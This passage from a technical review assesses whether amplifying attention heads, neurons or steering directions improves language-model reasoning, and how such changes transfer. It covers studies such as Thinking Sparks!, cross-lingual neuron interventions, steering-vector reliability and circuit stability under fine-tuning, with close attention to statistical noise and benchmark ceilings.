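| Selective Neuron Amplification | Another skill | Poetry fluency fell by 8 to 12 points |
| SAMI | Another skill | −1.8 and +1.0 points on a programming test |
| Constructive Circuit Amplification | Another skill | +0.2 points on average over four tests |
| RICE | Another skill | One fewer correct answer out of 198 in science |
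| Lu and colleagues | Another model | +4.8 and +2.2 points, with heads selected anew by the same rule |

The tests on other skills mostly checked for damage, and none found a large gain. A study can also reach a more distant step after failing a nearer one. For example, RICE's gain had already disappeared on new AIME problems when the models answered each one 16 times.

None of these studies amplified the same heads or neurons in a second model. Doing so would make no sense for models trained separately. Training starts from random weights, so head 5 of layer 10 in one model has no particular relation to the same head in another, even if the two have the same design. Specific heads can carry over only between versions of one model, but a rule for choosing heads can carry over to other models, as it did for Lu and colleagues.

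### Heads that appear during post-training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found heads that became important during training and then rescaled the same heads in the original model.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in two ways, by ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions and by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. They saved a copy every 100 steps and used a gradient method related to attribution patching to find each copy's circuit on AIME 2024 problems. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

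The original circuit had 56 heads. Fine-tuning added 34, and GRPO added 19 or 20, depending on the training questions. A version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs had 32 new heads. During fine-tuning, about half of the new heads appeared within 100 steps, and most of them stayed. During GRPO, heads appeared and disappeared, and their number rose and fell with the model's reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that tries out heads and keeps the useful ones.

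Some of this turnover may come from the method. A head counts as emergent when its score crosses a threshold, so a small change in score can add or remove a head. Park and colleagues also used different text to find the circuits. For the original model they used its own openings, such as "To determine", and for the trained models they used openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the new heads may simply handle the new style.

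Removing the emergent heads by setting them to zero gave mixed results. In DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, this lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem, while removing heads from a trivia circuit lowered the score to 0%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing the emergent heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

Park and colleagues rescaled about five emergent heads in the original Qwen model, and the next table shows the results. The GRPO heads come from a copy of that model trained for 100 steps on GSM8K.

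| Change to the original model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 38.5% | 56.0% |
| Fine-tuning heads × 1.3 | 0.0% | 37.3% | 58.2% |
| GRPO heads × 1.3 | 3.3% | 30.1% | 60.2% |
| GRPO heads × 0.5 | 3.3% | 42.1% | 63.0% |

On AMC, an easier competition from which students qualify for AIME, the GRPO row with halved heads is 12 points above the one with amplified heads, mostly because amplifying the heads lowered the score. The percentages fit a test of 83 problems, of which the unmodified model solved 32. It solved 25 with the heads amplified and 35 with them halved. The gain of three from halving is within the sampling error of about four problems. The loss of seven from amplifying is better supported, with a p-value of 0.016 if no other answers changed.

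Both changes raised the score on MATH, by 21 and 35 answers out of 500, with a sampling error of about 11. If the heads simply contributed to right answers, halving them should have lowered the score. Perhaps almost any disturbance helps this model, for example by interrupting repetition. In one of the paper's examples, the unmodified model repeats the same equations endlessly. Amplifying random heads by 1.3 would test this, but the paper doesn't include that control.

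On AIME, weakening the heads and amplifying them each cut the number of solved problems from four to one. Park and colleagues suggest that the heads suit AIME-style problems, because weakening them hurt the AIME score most. But amplifying them hurt it just as much, and a loss of three problems has a p-value of at least 0.25, so both drops could be due to chance.

GRPO training on GSM8K raised accuracy much more than amplifying the few heads that the training had brought out. After 100 to 200 steps, the model scored about 20% on AIME, 43% on AMC and 67% on MATH. Amplification was probably less effective because training had also changed what those heads compute and how other components use their output.

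A change in score on a short test can be noise. Park and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and scaled the heads that mattered only in this mode by 0.5. The score fell from 30.0% to 20.0% on AIME 2024 and rose from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2025, a change of three problems on each test. Two years of the same competition seem unlikely to need opposite settings, so the changes are probably noise.

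### Language-specific neurons

A model may have learned a task in English but do it badly in Hindi. If some neurons are specific to Hindi, strengthening them might help the model use what it learned in English when it works in Hindi. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B.

They trained both models on English examples of two tasks. In XNLI, the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. In XQuAD, it answers questions about a passage. They then tested the models in other languages, without training them on task examples in those languages.

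To find the neurons, they measured how often each one is active on Wikipedia text in 16 languages. Dividing these frequencies by their total gives shares P_l, and the neuron's score is their entropy:

score = −Σ P_l × log P_l

A neuron active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all 16 scores log 16, or about 2.8. Neurons with low scores count as language-specific. A second method ranks neurons by how often their activation exceeds a high percentile.

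During the test, Mondal and colleagues set each of the target language's neurons to its average or 90th-percentile value on Wikipedia text in that language. The table shows Llama's results with the entropy method. The XQuAD figures count only answers that match the reference exactly.

| Task | Language | Unchanged | Average value | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Vietnamese | 80.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
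| XNLI | Hindi | 75.0% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| XNLI | Urdu | 70.0% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| XQuAD | Vietnamese | 41% | 40% | 31% |
| XQuAD | Hindi | 38% | 40% | 36% |
| XQuAD | Chinese | 56% | 10% | 3% |

Across both models and both selection methods, these two settings raised the XNLI score in 5 of 24 cases, by at most 0.6 points. They raised the XQuAD score in 4 of 24 cases, and the largest gain was from 56% to 61%, for Chinese in Llama with the percentile method. The entropy method selected largely different neurons, and setting those to their average value gave a score of 10%.

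Some of the large losses on XQuAD occurred because the model's answers still contained much of the reference answer but did not match it exactly. With Mistral's Chinese neurons at the 90th percentile, exact matches fell from 47% to 0%, but the score for partial overlap fell only from 74.9 to 61.6.

This intervention gives a neuron the same value at every token, so it is not amplification in the strict sense. It erases any information the neuron's activation carried about the input. A multiplier would keep that information and might do less damage. But Mondal and colleagues also fine-tuned the selected neurons, which lets their values vary with the input, and found no improvement on XNLI. Training random neurons gave similar results.

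They suspect that the neurons also take part in the task itself. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) offers another possible reason for the failure. It describes neurons that move a model's internal state between the regions used for particular languages and a region shared by all of them. Many of these neurons are not specific to one language, so a search for language-specific neurons would miss them. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) also uses the neurons that languages share, in this case to choose a third language as a bridge between two others.

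### Steering directions on new inputs

Researchers have tested transfer more thoroughly for added directions than for multipliers. In 2024, Tan and colleagues steered Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat towards many behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recounts that the effect varied widely between inputs and was the opposite of what was intended on a significant share of them. Part of the cause was a preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other. Adding new instructions to the prompt weakened the effect.

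Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven types of prompt for computing the steering direction. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, but all often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. An average can hide these reversals. For example, if steering shifts the answer by +1 on 70% of inputs and by −1 on the other 30%, the average shift is still +0.4. Braun and colleagues also found that steering works better when the differences between paired training examples point in similar directions, which researchers can check before they steer the model.

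The examples used to compute a direction can also be poor. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the direction for reflection, which means stopping to recheck a step. SEAL, an existing method, finds places in a model's reasoning where a word such as "wait" signals reflection. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue ten times from each of 541 such places. The model never reflected in the continuations from 292 of these places, and it reflected in at least eight of the ten from only 36.

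They then steered the model away from reflection on MATH-500, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens. A direction built from the 36 stable places gave 49.6% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for all 541 places and an average of 42.5% for random sets of 36. The random sets are the right control because they rule out the possibility that the gain came from using fewer examples.

### Steering directions in new models

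Zhuang and colleagues also removed a part of their direction that was related to the content of the questions. They applied the resulting direction unchanged to two other models, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 81.2% |

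These gains of 43 to 88 answers are far beyond sampling error. Other groups made the last two models by training the source model further with reinforcement learning, so they are more closely related to it than Zhuang and colleagues' description of a shared architecture suggests. The result is therefore good evidence that a direction can survive further training, but only weak evidence that it transfers to unrelated models.

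It is less clear that steering improved the reasoning. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, many of the source model's answers are cut off, and it scores only 18.2%. Steering shortened the average answer from 1,547 words to 1,008, which lets more answers finish within the limit. A test with a much higher limit would separate this benefit from better reasoning.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) comes close to that test. Its steering direction also discourages rechecking, and it comes from a single solution by Qwen3-1.7B. On MATH-500, where unsteered answers averaged 5,602 tokens, steered answers used 31.3% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell by 3.05 points. SEAL had raised accuracy by 12.6 points in Zhuang's source model, but it lowered accuracy by 1.75 points in Vitenko's experiment on a similar set of MATH questions. The models differ, but the token limit probably explains much of the contrast.

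Vitenko then transferred the direction to larger models. Their internal states have different sizes, so he ran the same text through a pair of models and fitted a linear map from one model's states to the other's. The next table shows the results on 400 MATH questions and 128 competition problems.

| Qwen3 model | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Accuracy change, competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
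| 1.7B (source) | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 points | −3.2 points |
| 30B | 30.2% | −0.6 points | −5.4 points |
| 235B | 35.1% | −0.8 points | −5.6 points |

The effect on answer length carried over to a model more than a hundred times as large. Random directions sent through the same maps made answers longer, so the maps alone don't explain why the answers got shorter. But Vitenko had to tune the strength for each model, from 0.75 to 1.5 times the length of the internal state, and all the models belong to one family. The direction also carried over to harder questions, but did harm there. Rechecking is often useful on those problems, and the steering removes useful checks along with useless ones.

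### Whether components keep their role after training

When a developer updates a model, anyone who has found components to amplify must decide whether to search again. The evidence that added vectors carry over to other versions is fairly encouraging. Besides the result on DeepScaleR and Nemotron, Sinii and colleagues swapped trained vectors between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, and between two versions of Llama 3.1. In most cases, vectors from another version still gave a noticeable part of the gain that the model's own vectors gave.

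The evidence on components is more mixed. The 72 heads that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-7B still worked in versions trained on arithmetic, but those versions also relied on other heads. In *Thinking Sparks!*, about two-thirds of the original circuit's heads remained active after training on R1's outputs.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits through ten epochs of fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They treated each weight matrix of a head or feed-forward block as a component and measured the causal effect I of every connection between components. The distance between two versions of a circuit is the sum of the changes:

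distance = Σ |I_before − I_after|

Connections in the attention layers changed much more than those in the feed-forward layers, even on a task the model already did well. This suggests that a set of neurons may stay valid longer than a set of heads.

However, part of the difference may be measurement error. Chen and colleagues also computed circuits from two random samples of the same data in the same model. In one of their experiments, the two rankings of connections had a correlation of 0.96 for feed-forward layers and 0.78 for attention. Attention circuits therefore differ more between searches even without training. To measure the effect of training alone, one would subtract the distance between two searches of an unchanged model.

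They also tested whether the original circuit is a good guide to which components to train. They trained 800 components found in advance and, for comparison, 800 random ones. On arithmetic, training either set worked better than training every component, but the chosen components had no clear advantage over the random ones. Training components found after an ordinary training run worked better. That result helps explain the failure, but the method isn't practical because it requires training the model first to learn which components to train.

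Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found before training cannot reliably guide that training. Circuit Condensation gives some evidence that important connections survive training more often than this suggests. After Senthil Kumar trained models to fit a behaviour into fewer connections, the circuit found in the original model contained a median of 100% of the remaining connections, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size. This is a favourable case because the training aimed to reproduce the original model's outputs.

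None of these experiments reapplied a multiplier above 1 after further training. Until someone does, it is safest to rerun the old setting on the validation questions after each update, and to compare it with the unmodified new version and a few random sets of components. If the gain has shrunk, the search for components needs repeating, and the multiplier needs a new sweep even if the components are still the right ones. After a new pre-training run, the old head and neuron numbers are meaningless, so retesting the old setting would not be useful.

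### How model size and easy benchmarks limit the evidence

Most of the accuracy results come from models with up to about 13 billion parameters. Small models often have faults that larger ones lack, such as repeating themselves endlessly or ignoring the answer format, and several of the largest gains came from repairing such faults. These gains are weak evidence of how the same method would affect a stronger model.

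The studies of mixture-of-experts routing are the main exception, but they don't show a dependable gain in large models either. Their results also can't show whether amplifying attention heads or neurons would produce one, because changing routing weights affects a model differently. Only the developer can run the test on a model whose weights are private.

Benchmarks add a limit of their own. Suppose that a model answers a share B of the questions correctly, and that an intervention corrects a share f of its wrong answers and breaks a share b of its right ones. The change in accuracy is:

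gain = f × (1 − B) − b × B

With f at 10% and b at 1%, the same intervention has very different results depending on the starting score:

| Accuracy before | Change in points |
|---|---|
| 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | +1.2 |
| 90% | +0.1 |
| 97% | −0.7 |

The break-even point is f/(f + b), about 91% here. An amplification that helps a weak model can therefore hurt a strong one on the same test, even if it corrects the same fraction of each model's mistakes. In practice, f may also fall as B rises, because the questions a strong model still gets wrong are the hardest.

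GSM8K and MATH leave little room for improvement, even for fairly small current models. In Vitenko's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B scored 90.3% on GSM8K without steering, and the three larger Qwen3 models scored between 97.8% and 99.2% on the 400 MATH questions. The 235-billion-parameter model missed about three of those questions on average, so no intervention could have raised its score by more than 0.8 points.

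Even a real improvement would be hard to detect in a model that already scores 97%. If an intervention corrected a tenth of the model's mistakes without causing new ones, accuracy would rise by 0.3 percentage points. Detecting that would take about 2,600 questions, twice as many as the GSM8K test set contains.

Harder questions leave more room for improvement, but the available sets are small. Qwen3-235B averaged 83.4% on Vitenko's 128 competition problems, the equivalent of missing about 21. Correcting a tenth of those would add about two correct answers. A convincing test on a strong model needs several hundred problems at least that hard.
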